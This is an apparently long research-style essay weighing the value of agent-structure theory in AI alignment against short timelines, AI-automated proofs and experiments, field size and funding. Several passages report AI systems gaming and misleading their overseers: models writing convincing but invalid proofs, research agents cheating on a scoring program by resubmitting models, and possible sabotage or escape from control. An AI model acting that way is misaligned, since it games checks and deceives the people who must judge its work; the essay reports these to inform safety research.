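With three years left, theorists have a reasonable chance of finishing the theory only if AI immediately speeds up everything they do. A gradual speed-up helps much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, describes an optimistic case in which AIs make safety and security work three times as fast for one year, then ten times as fast for another. He expects delays and other difficulties to remove half the benefit, which leaves about six extra years' worth of research. Added to the three calendar years, that makes nine, which gives a 2% chance of finishing the theory in the model above.

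Few people are certain of a single forecast, however. Someone who gives the three-year forecast a 60% chance and the 24-year forecast 40% should put the chance of finishing in time at about 15%, even if research continues at its present speed. Nearly all of that comes from the longer forecast. Short timelines therefore reduce the theory's expected value roughly in proportion to their probability, but not to zero unless one rules out longer timelines. Research that would be useful under either forecast still has an advantage.

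### What AI can now prove

In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated, so it is no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. Epoch's June 2026 update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, even though mathematicians had written the problems to have definite answers that a program could grade.

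In October 2026 OpenAI went beyond set problems and published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). A referee reading one manuscript every working day would need almost three years to read them all.

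AI systems also help to settle open questions. Resolution's founders cite the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which turned out to be false. They say people developed the method interactively, then left it to run on a large set of well-defined problems.

Proving an agent-structure theorem isn't yet a well-defined problem. If someone could state one precisely, these results suggest that an AI system might well prove or refute it. So the model above may underestimate how much AI would speed up proofs, since a tenfold speedup is modest for a system that can write hundreds of papers. But a larger speedup would hardly change the middle row of the table, where working out what to prove already takes up most of the remaining time.

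### Theory as a filter

Resolution's founders are betting that theory will make alignment research easier to automate. AI systems can propose far more ideas than people have time to examine, so researchers need ways to discard the bad ones. Experiments and proofs can both do this, but the founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

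Testing AI-generated ideas mathematically as well as experimentally can screen out many more of the unsound ones. Suppose one idea in 100 is sound, sound ideas always pass both tests, and each test lets through 10% of the unsound ones. Of the ideas that pass the experiment, only about 9% are sound. If they must also pass a mathematical check whose errors are independent of the experiment's, the figure rises to about 50%. Researchers could then run many more investigations at once, because they would waste less time on false progress.

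However, the filters have to fail for different reasons. If a team adopts a poor definition of planning, proves a theorem about it, and trains a probe to detect planning in that sense, the proof may be valid and the probe accurate. The idea would then pass both filters, but neither would reveal that the definition misses the kind of planning that makes a system dangerous.

Much of the theory that Resolution proposes is less exposed to this problem than work on agent structure. One aim is to prove that certain training procedures, such as debate between AI systems before a judge, make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training time and data. Researchers design these procedures themselves, so they can at least specify them exactly. They hope to prove the guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then use experiments to bring actual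 practice closer to those assumptions. An agent-structure theorem would have to cover systems that nobody designed, and researchers first have to decide what counts as a plan or a goal inside them.

The founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the best human researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove. They describe their own theories as toy models, so experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof. No existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and the founders call doing so within two or three years an immense challenge. They aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems don't try to sabotage it.

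### A shortage of statements

A computer can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people intend. For example, Altair's inequality puts a lower bound of $1-\epsilon$ on a score he hasn't defined. An AI system told to find a definition that makes the inequality true could give a score of 1 to every policy that passes Altair's tests of performance and length, and 0 to every other policy. The inequality would then hold with $\epsilon = 0$, and Lean would accept the proof.

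That trick is easy to notice, but a long and sophisticated definition could hide a subtler version. For example, a definition could correctly assign 0 to lookup tables and 1 to ideal planners, yet measure only how much a policy compresses its behaviour. Wentworth expected people to send him such solutions to the wrong question, and AI systems could produce thousands of them.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains why this is worse than an ordinary risk of error. He sorts research by how people judge it. In some fields they can watch a number improve, such as a model's error rate. In what he calls normal science, they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement that way is much weaker. He counts mathematics as normal science but attempts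 to formalise agency as conceptual research, so an agent-structure theorem belongs partly to each. AI systems are now very good at the mathematics, which people can check, but the dispute over whether a definition captures agency could go on for years.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought Carlsmith had missed how heavily ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different numbers. Somebody has to work out what each number measures before another experiment can help. The objection is fair, but it broadens Carlsmith's concern without answering it, because it implies that people could also misjudge AI-written experimental work.

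Abram Demski, then an independent researcher, reports in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that when he gave AI systems a technical problem from his research, they returned plausible-looking proofs that assumed in one step what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model to fool him for a while, and he needed longer to find the holes in proofs by o1, a later OpenAI model. He had expected a weak prover to write valid steps and fail to reach the conclusion, but these systems reached the conclusion through an invalid step. He concluded that when they couldn't be both convincing and correct, they were strongly biased toward being convincing.

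Demski's examples are now old, and he had already proposed a way to deal with flawed proofs. A colleague predicted that later models would write proofs with flaws that Demski couldn't find without a team of mathematicians. Demski answered that he could ask for a machine-checkable version and count the attempt as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. OpenAI has since published many machine-checkable proofs. But nobody can check a definition of agency this way, so the preference for convincing answers remains a problem there.

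A commenter doubted that an AI whose safety ideas sound good but don't work could have good enough ideas to drive its own improvement. Demski replied that developers can test a proposed improvement for its immediate effects and discard the failures, but can't test its long-term effects as quickly. On his account, AI systems will become reliable first where feedback is fast, so they would become reliable later at work on a theory meant to describe systems that don't exist yet.

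Bowkis (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that AI systems doing research could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even without intending sabotage. If people train or select these systems on the reviews their work receives, the remaining mistakes will be mostly the ones reviewers miss. The mistakes may also be unlike human ones, and the same mistake may occur in many places because the systems share training data or are copies of one model. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw and their errors are independent, all five miss it 0.03% of the time. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, all five miss it 20% of the time. A laboratory that checks AI-written definitions by asking more AIs may therefore learn much less than it expects.

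Faster proofs can still help with definitions, because mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong by trying to prove something with it. This is the best reply to the claim that agent-structure work lacks statements rather than proofs. Suppose it takes a month to think of a definition of agent structure and a year to work out its consequences. Ten attempts then take almost eleven years. If an AI system can work out the consequences in a day, ten attempts take a little over ten months, even though people still think of every definition. Theorists spend some of the time they call "working out what to prove" on proofs that fail, so the fraction $q$ in the model above may be smaller than it looks.

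A theorist could, for example, ask whether a proposed definition gives a high score to Flint's program, which models and plans without separate parts for each. The theorist could also ask whether the definition permits a short policy with an encrypted world model, or makes Altair's inequality trivial. These are mathematical questions once the definition is precise, so AI systems can eliminate definitions with unwanted consequences. They can't show that a remaining definition is the right one, but the theorist would have far fewer definitions to argue about.

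### Experiments that AI can run

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI systems can also take over some experimental work. They gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception, revealing private information, and agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

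Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed,

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

and it combined these fractions with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on another therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 45%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never learned that there was one more benchmark, which the researchers kept back to test whether the improvement was genuine.

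The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to nearly all the automated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

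Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how those ideas performed. The agents' figure was also exaggerated because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. A more informative finding about what human researchers can add is that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

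In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the comparison makes its result look better than it is. The experiment still shows that a model can help align a somewhat stronger one. The agents in the main experiments cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

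The agents succeeded at problems that people had already turned into measurements. The choice of measurements mattered, because when Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Designing a benchmark for such a fault is the experimental counterpart of choosing a definition for a theorem, and people still do most of the work in both.

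The study therefore supports different conclusions for funders and researchers. A funder who wants to remove known faults should probably buy a lot of agent work, which costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. A researcher planning the next three years has less reason to remove known faults by hand and more reason to work on problems nobody has formulated well. Agent structure is one such problem. Predicting which faults the next generation of models will have is another, and a researcher who works on that will usually learn sooner whether the formulation was any good.

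### Waiting or preparing

If research will soon take much less work, it may be better to postpone it. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests putting off some engineering-heavy projects until AI agents can carry out a detailed plan for them. Suppose a project would take a person a year now, but in eighteen months an AI will be able to finish it in one month. Waiting would delay the result by seven months but save a year of work, which is worthwhile unless somebody needs the result in the meantime.

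Long proofs of well-stated lemmas are good candidates to postpone, because AI systems may soon do in an afternoon what took researchers months in 2026. The same is true of the routine work of extending the theorems on world models to slightly more general environments, where the definitions are already in place.

Choosing definitions is different, because faster proofs help only a team that already has a statement to prove. Suppose an agent-structure result needs two years of work on the statement and five on the proof, three years remain, and AI will make proofs ten times faster in the third year. A team that starts on the statement now will finish it in two years and the proof six months later, while a team that waits two years for better AI will still be working on the statement when the three years end.

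*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that partial progress in agent foundations can be valuable even if human researchers alone would need decades to produce anything practical. Its reason is that the better people already understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI systems to extend it. This argument matters less for interpretability and methods for controlling AI, which may be useful soon anyway.

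The argument fails if AI systems become good at choosing definitions at about the same time as they become good at everything else, because human preparation would then save them little work. Carlsmith expects that AIs able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He wants developers to reach that level safely by first automating experimental research, then using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, they could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. He is cautiously optimistic that this route won't require major conceptual advances beforehand. If he is right, most of the work on agent structure can wait for better researchers, though he assumes that somebody will have to do a good deal of conceptual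 work before anyone can safely build superintelligence.

But he also warns that such AIs may arrive very shortly before much more dangerous ones. Preparation would matter most if the gap is short, because people would have to judge AI-written definitions quickly. They could do this better if they already had a list of hard cases and had agreed on what a good definition should imply about each. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* takes a similar view of research automation in general. It expresses doubt that the AI systems of its time could automate research itself, including coming up with ideas, but argues that people can already prepare for systems that will.

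For agent structure, theorists could prepare something like the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. They might collect twenty systems, including a lookup table, a wall-follower, a chess engine and a thermostat, and agree on how much agent structure each one has. They could then show fifteen to an AI system that is searching for a definition and hold back the other five. A definition that was merely fitted to the fifteen would probably fail on some of the hidden five. If a definition passed, the much faster work of finding out what it implies could begin.

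They would find it hard to agree on the answers. The list would have to include Flint's program, which should score low if the theorem is meant to help inspectors replace a system's goal, and high if it is meant to show whether a system can pursue a goal in an unfamiliar situation. Theorists can decide which purpose the theorem should serve without a proof, and before AI systems get any better.

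## Whether the work is neglected, and what one more researcher would add

Few people are available to draw up such a list of hard cases. That is a reason to join them, because a newcomer to a tiny field can do work that would otherwise not happen. The strength of this argument depends on how many people and how much money the field already has, and only rough counts are available.

### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 full-time researchers in technical AI safety. Only eight of them work in agent foundations: five at Dovetail, two at a group called CORAL and one at Orthogonal.

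The author found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. One organisation appears twice in the list, with different numbers. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that the method counts staff at AI safety organisations and misses many academics. The figure for Dovetail may be too high. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Altair put his group's average for that year at two full-time researchers. Dovetail's four fellows then worked about 1,000 paid hours in total by mid-February 2025, roughly six months of one full-time job.

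*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field by research agenda and estimates how many full-time researchers work on each.

| Research agenda | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training | more than 500 |
| Attacking models to expose faults | more than 100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | 30–60 |
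| Guarantees that hold with enough resources | 5–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| Agent foundations | no estimate |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the same person can appear in several. They describe the largest figure as true "in some sense", since it covers teams at most of the big AI companies. The total also depends heavily on definitions, because the count of 620 includes only 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

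The review lists eight people under agent foundations, including Altair, Harwood and Demski. It does not list Richens or Nayebi, who proved several of the theorems on world models, so counting by that label misses some of the people who have made the most progress. The list also includes people who work on other things, such as Demski, who studies tiling. Even at Dovetail, only two of the first five talks listed in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* were clearly about agent-structure theorems. Nobody has published a count of the people trying to prove such theorems. A reasonable guess is ten, many of them part-time.

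### Money

Dovetail has worked with very little money. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) describes a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, of which about $24,000 had gone to the four fellows at $25 an hour. Later that year the group won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dovetail (2025) advertised a ten-week fellowship for four to six people at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, and some fellows could stay for a year. The advertisement doesn't give the size of the grant, but six people working full-time for a year would earn £216,000. Dovetail offered another ten-week fellowship in 2026, according to the listing *Research Fellowship (2026)*.

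Far more money goes to alignment theory in general. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund shortlisted 101 and chose 60, and that new partners had raised its total to £27 million. The winners include economists studying how rules and incentives could help control AI, and physicists trying to make the results of training more predictable.

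The fund's closest topic to agent structure is probably how training and a network's inductive biases affect the way it generalises, which is covered in The Alignment Project's *Learning Theory*. An answer could help show which networks training favours, but it would not show what every capable policy must contain. Some of the 60 projects may still bear on agent structure, but AISI's announcement gives no separate total for that work.

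The largest grant is from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, which will receive $108 million, plus up to $52 million more depending on its hiring and computing needs. The money pays for both theory and experiments, and the grant announcement doesn't break it down by team, so outsiders can't tell how much will reach Resolution's five agent foundations researchers. Those researchers are working on other problems, so it would be wrong to count the grant as money for the theorems Altair wants to prove, even though the base amount alone is 1,800 times the $60,000 he received.

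### The eleventh researcher and the thousand-and-first

The usual argument for neglected work assumes diminishing returns. The first people in a field take the most promising problems, and later arrivals have to choose from what is left. A common way to model this is to suppose that every doubling of the field adds the same amount of value. A field of $n$ people then produces

$$V(n) = k \ln n,$$

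where $k$ measures how tractable the problem is and how much a solution would matter. One more person adds $k \ln\frac{n+1}{n}$, or about $k/n$. The eleventh person in a field of ten adds $0.095k$, and the thousand-and-first person in a field of a thousand adds $0.001k$. If solutions to the two problems would matter equally, the small field's problem would have to be about 95 times less tractable before the newcomer did better in the large one.

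The factor of 95 depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish.

| What the field's output grows with | Advantage of joining the field of ten |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of its size | 95 times |
| Square root of its size | 10 times |
| Its size | none |

Some made-up probabilities show how easily the difference in tractability could cancel the advantage. Suppose theorists have a 30% chance of finding a good definition of agent structure, a theorem using it has a 30% chance of describing trained networks, and the work has a 15% chance of being finished in time, as in the earlier example that mixed short and long forecasts. If these chances are independent, all three happen about 1.4% of the time. If experimental work has a 50% chance of mattering for dangerous systems, it is about 37 times more tractable than the theory. Under logarithmic returns, a new theorist still does about 2.6 times as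 much good as a new experimenter, but under square-root returns, the theorist does only about a quarter as much.

Nobody knows which curve is right, but the logarithm can't be right for very small fields, because it makes the value of the first person infinite. Anyone who relied on it would favor almost any idea that nobody had tried, including terrible ones. A very small field may even have increasing returns for a while. Someone working alone on a definition of planning has nobody else to find its flaws, so a second person could more than double the output.

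The answer also depends on where one draws the field's boundaries. Agent foundations has roughly ten people, compared with roughly a thousand in all of experimental alignment. But experimental work also contains small fields. The 2025 review estimates that only four full-time researchers work on connections between how humans and neural networks learn, and Bush and colleagues probably had few competitors when they looked for plans in Sokoban networks. A researcher can therefore find a neglected problem without giving up experiments.

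### Why the field is small

A field may be small because people who understood it decided that it wasn't worth their time. MIRI's leaders knew agent foundations better than almost anyone, and they stopped funding it. If they were right, the small number of researchers is a reason against adding another.

The usual reply is that funders and employers prefer work with quick, visible results. Altair's experience partly supports this. His first paid fellowship produced explanatory posts and two small original results, but no papers. He contrasts it with short programmes in which people train a small model, run an experiment and write a paper within three months, often even if the result surprises them. He says agent foundations seems to need longer to produce anything useful. The 2025 review has a related bias, as its compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems".

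But a hopeless field would also produce no quick results, so their absence can't show which explanation is right. Altair wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research, and that part of the problem may be his own skill. The quick progress on world models is better evidence that the field is more promising than its size suggests.

Altair received 14 applications for his first paid fellowship, and noticed that most came from people who already belonged to the agent foundations community or seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI. This suggests that few mathematicians elsewhere had considered the problem and rejected it, and most had probably never heard of it. When AISI offered much more money for a wider range of topics, hundreds of institutions responded.

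Small size should therefore lower our estimate of the field's promise, but perhaps not by much. Suppose half of such problems are promising. If 90% of the unpromising ones attract few researchers, and 30% of the promising ones do too because they are obscure or slow, then a quarter of the neglected problems are promising. Learning that a problem is neglected would then halve the chance that it is promising. Halving hardly matters against a 95-fold advantage, but it matters a good deal if the other discounts have already removed most of that advantage. Rejection by people who had studied the problem closely would deserve more weight, but MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other technical work.

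### What the newcomer would do otherwise

Two people could contribute equally to an agent-structure theorem, but alignment research may lose more by recruiting one than the other. It loses nothing by recruiting someone who would otherwise teach topology, but if the recruit would otherwise look for planners in language models, it loses all of her experiments.

Proving agent-structure theorems and running alignment experiments take partly different skills. Dovetail asks applicants to be ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics, and its projects don't directly involve machine learning. A good mathematician who has never trained a network can start there, but might spend months becoming an average experimenter. Someone who is already excellent at building experiments has much less reason to switch to theorem-proving.

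OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces its $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, makes a similar point about institutions. AI companies are well placed to do work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but OpenAI thinks they have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It wants independent teams to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas, including some that would still matter if today's methods stopped scaling. This division of labour is sensible but not strict, since Richens and colleagues proved their theorem at Google DeepMind.

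A newcomer also uses other people's time. Altair found that he could not keep up with four fellows' technical projects, even though he had suggested some of them. He also turned away some applicants because they were too advanced for him to help. A fifth junior researcher might therefore add little to such a group, while an experienced mathematician who could supervise four others might add more than the simple model predicts.

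Short visits are particularly inefficient. Altair estimated in 2025 that preparing a new person for research takes about three months. Dovetail later estimated that it takes six weeks to learn enough to see how the field's concepts relate to its problems. Even on the shorter estimate, a ten-week fellow has only four weeks left for research, while someone who stays for a year has 46. The question for a prospective researcher is therefore whether to commit several years.

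The work a new researcher should do has also changed. Altair wanted to pay contractors to write machine-checkable proofs of the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, a result in control theory about when a controller must contain a model of the disturbances it corrects. He found this would cost far too much. AI systems can now do much of this work, so the field has more need of people who can tell when a definition is wrong.

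### When a small group breaks up

The 2025 headcount lists ten people in MIRI's technical research, which it marks as closed in 2024, and eight at the other groups. One institute's decision therefore removed more than half of the 18 people listed in the field, which no single employer could do to experimental alignment work.

The researchers still know what they learned, and some kept working independently with little funding. If they leave the field for good, their papers will remain. Gillen recommends the papers in MIRI's 2017 research agenda to anyone who wants the background to his team's work. But papers rarely record which definitions someone tried and abandoned, so newcomers may repeat the same failures.

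Altair estimates that preparing a new researcher takes three months, so preparing eight replacements would take two person-years before they did any research, and someone who already knew the field would have to teach them. Keeping a few experts at work is therefore worth more than their current results suggest, especially if governments might one day slow AI development and give theorists more time. This is a good reason to keep the field from disappearing, but a much weaker reason to expand it from 20 people to 200.

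Resolution has brought several former MIRI researchers back together, which reduces the immediate danger. But they now depend on one organisation, whose only funder so far is Coefficient Giving.

### Helping people to build agents

A good theory of agents might help engineers build better ones. Suppose somebody proved that, beyond a certain variety of goals and environments, the most efficient agent must keep its world model separate from its planner. An inspector would know to look for these two parts, but an AI developer would also know to build them. A method for finding the part of a network that accepts goals could likewise help a company make its products more capable as well as safer.

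The existing theorems carry less of this risk. Richens and colleagues showed that a sufficiently general agent already encodes a world model, however its developers trained it, so learning this doesn't give a developer a better agent. Engineers have also built systems with explicit models and planners, such as chess programs, for decades, so the general idea is already well known. The danger would come from a result that showed precisely which design was more efficient, or how to train it.

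Even a small acceleration could outweigh a theorist's year of work, because it takes time away from everyone working on safety. If a theorist's result brought superintelligence forward by one day, the 620 researchers in the 2025 count would lose 620 days between them, or about 1.7 years. If a year of each person's time is equally valuable, then to expect a year of work to do more good than harm, the theorist would have to be confident that the expected acceleration was less than about 14 hours.

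Most theorems would probably fall far below that limit, even though it sounds strict. A proof that a capable policy cannot be a lookup table is unlikely to speed up companies with thousands of engineers by even an hour. A theorem about efficient designs deserves more caution, and its discoverer could show it to safety researchers before publishing. Secrecy also has drawbacks, as it may have had at MIRI.

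### After the 2026 grants

Alignment theory as a whole is no longer short of money. Resolution aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time people within two years. The 2025 review's estimates for eight theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers, even with some people counted more than once. Not all of Resolution's staff will be theorists, and some have moved from those agendas, but the organisation could be as large as most of the earlier field. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described its plans as a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets". That was fair in June, when Resolution was new, but it fits less well after a grant of this size.

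Agent foundations is still a small field. Adding Resolution's five researchers to the eight in the 2025 count makes 13, fewer than the 18 before MIRI's team left. Under the logarithmic model, the next person to join would add about 37% less than when there were eight, but still much more than someone joining a field of hundreds. The number of people working on agent-structure theorems in particular has hardly changed.

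The grants weaken the claim that funders refuse to pay for theory. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's award six weeks after their first conversation. If a well-developed proposal on agent structure now failed to get funding, its author would have to take more seriously the possibility that funders had understood it and judged it unpromising. The author could still answer that Resolution won its grant by promising fast theory with tight feedback, which the search for a definition of agency may never provide. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to outside researchers and has not ruled out spending some of it on slower work.

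More money in the field makes a donor's next dollar less valuable, but it also makes it easier for a mathematician who could do this research to find a salary. People who can lead a group are now probably scarcer than the money to pay them. But the money could also draw people away from the theorems. Resolution says it pays well above the norms for nonprofits and universities, whereas Dovetail's 2025 fellows earned at a rate of £36,000 a year. A mathematician good enough to make progress on agent structure would be welcome on several better-paid projects in alignment theory, so the theorems could remain neglected even as the field grows.
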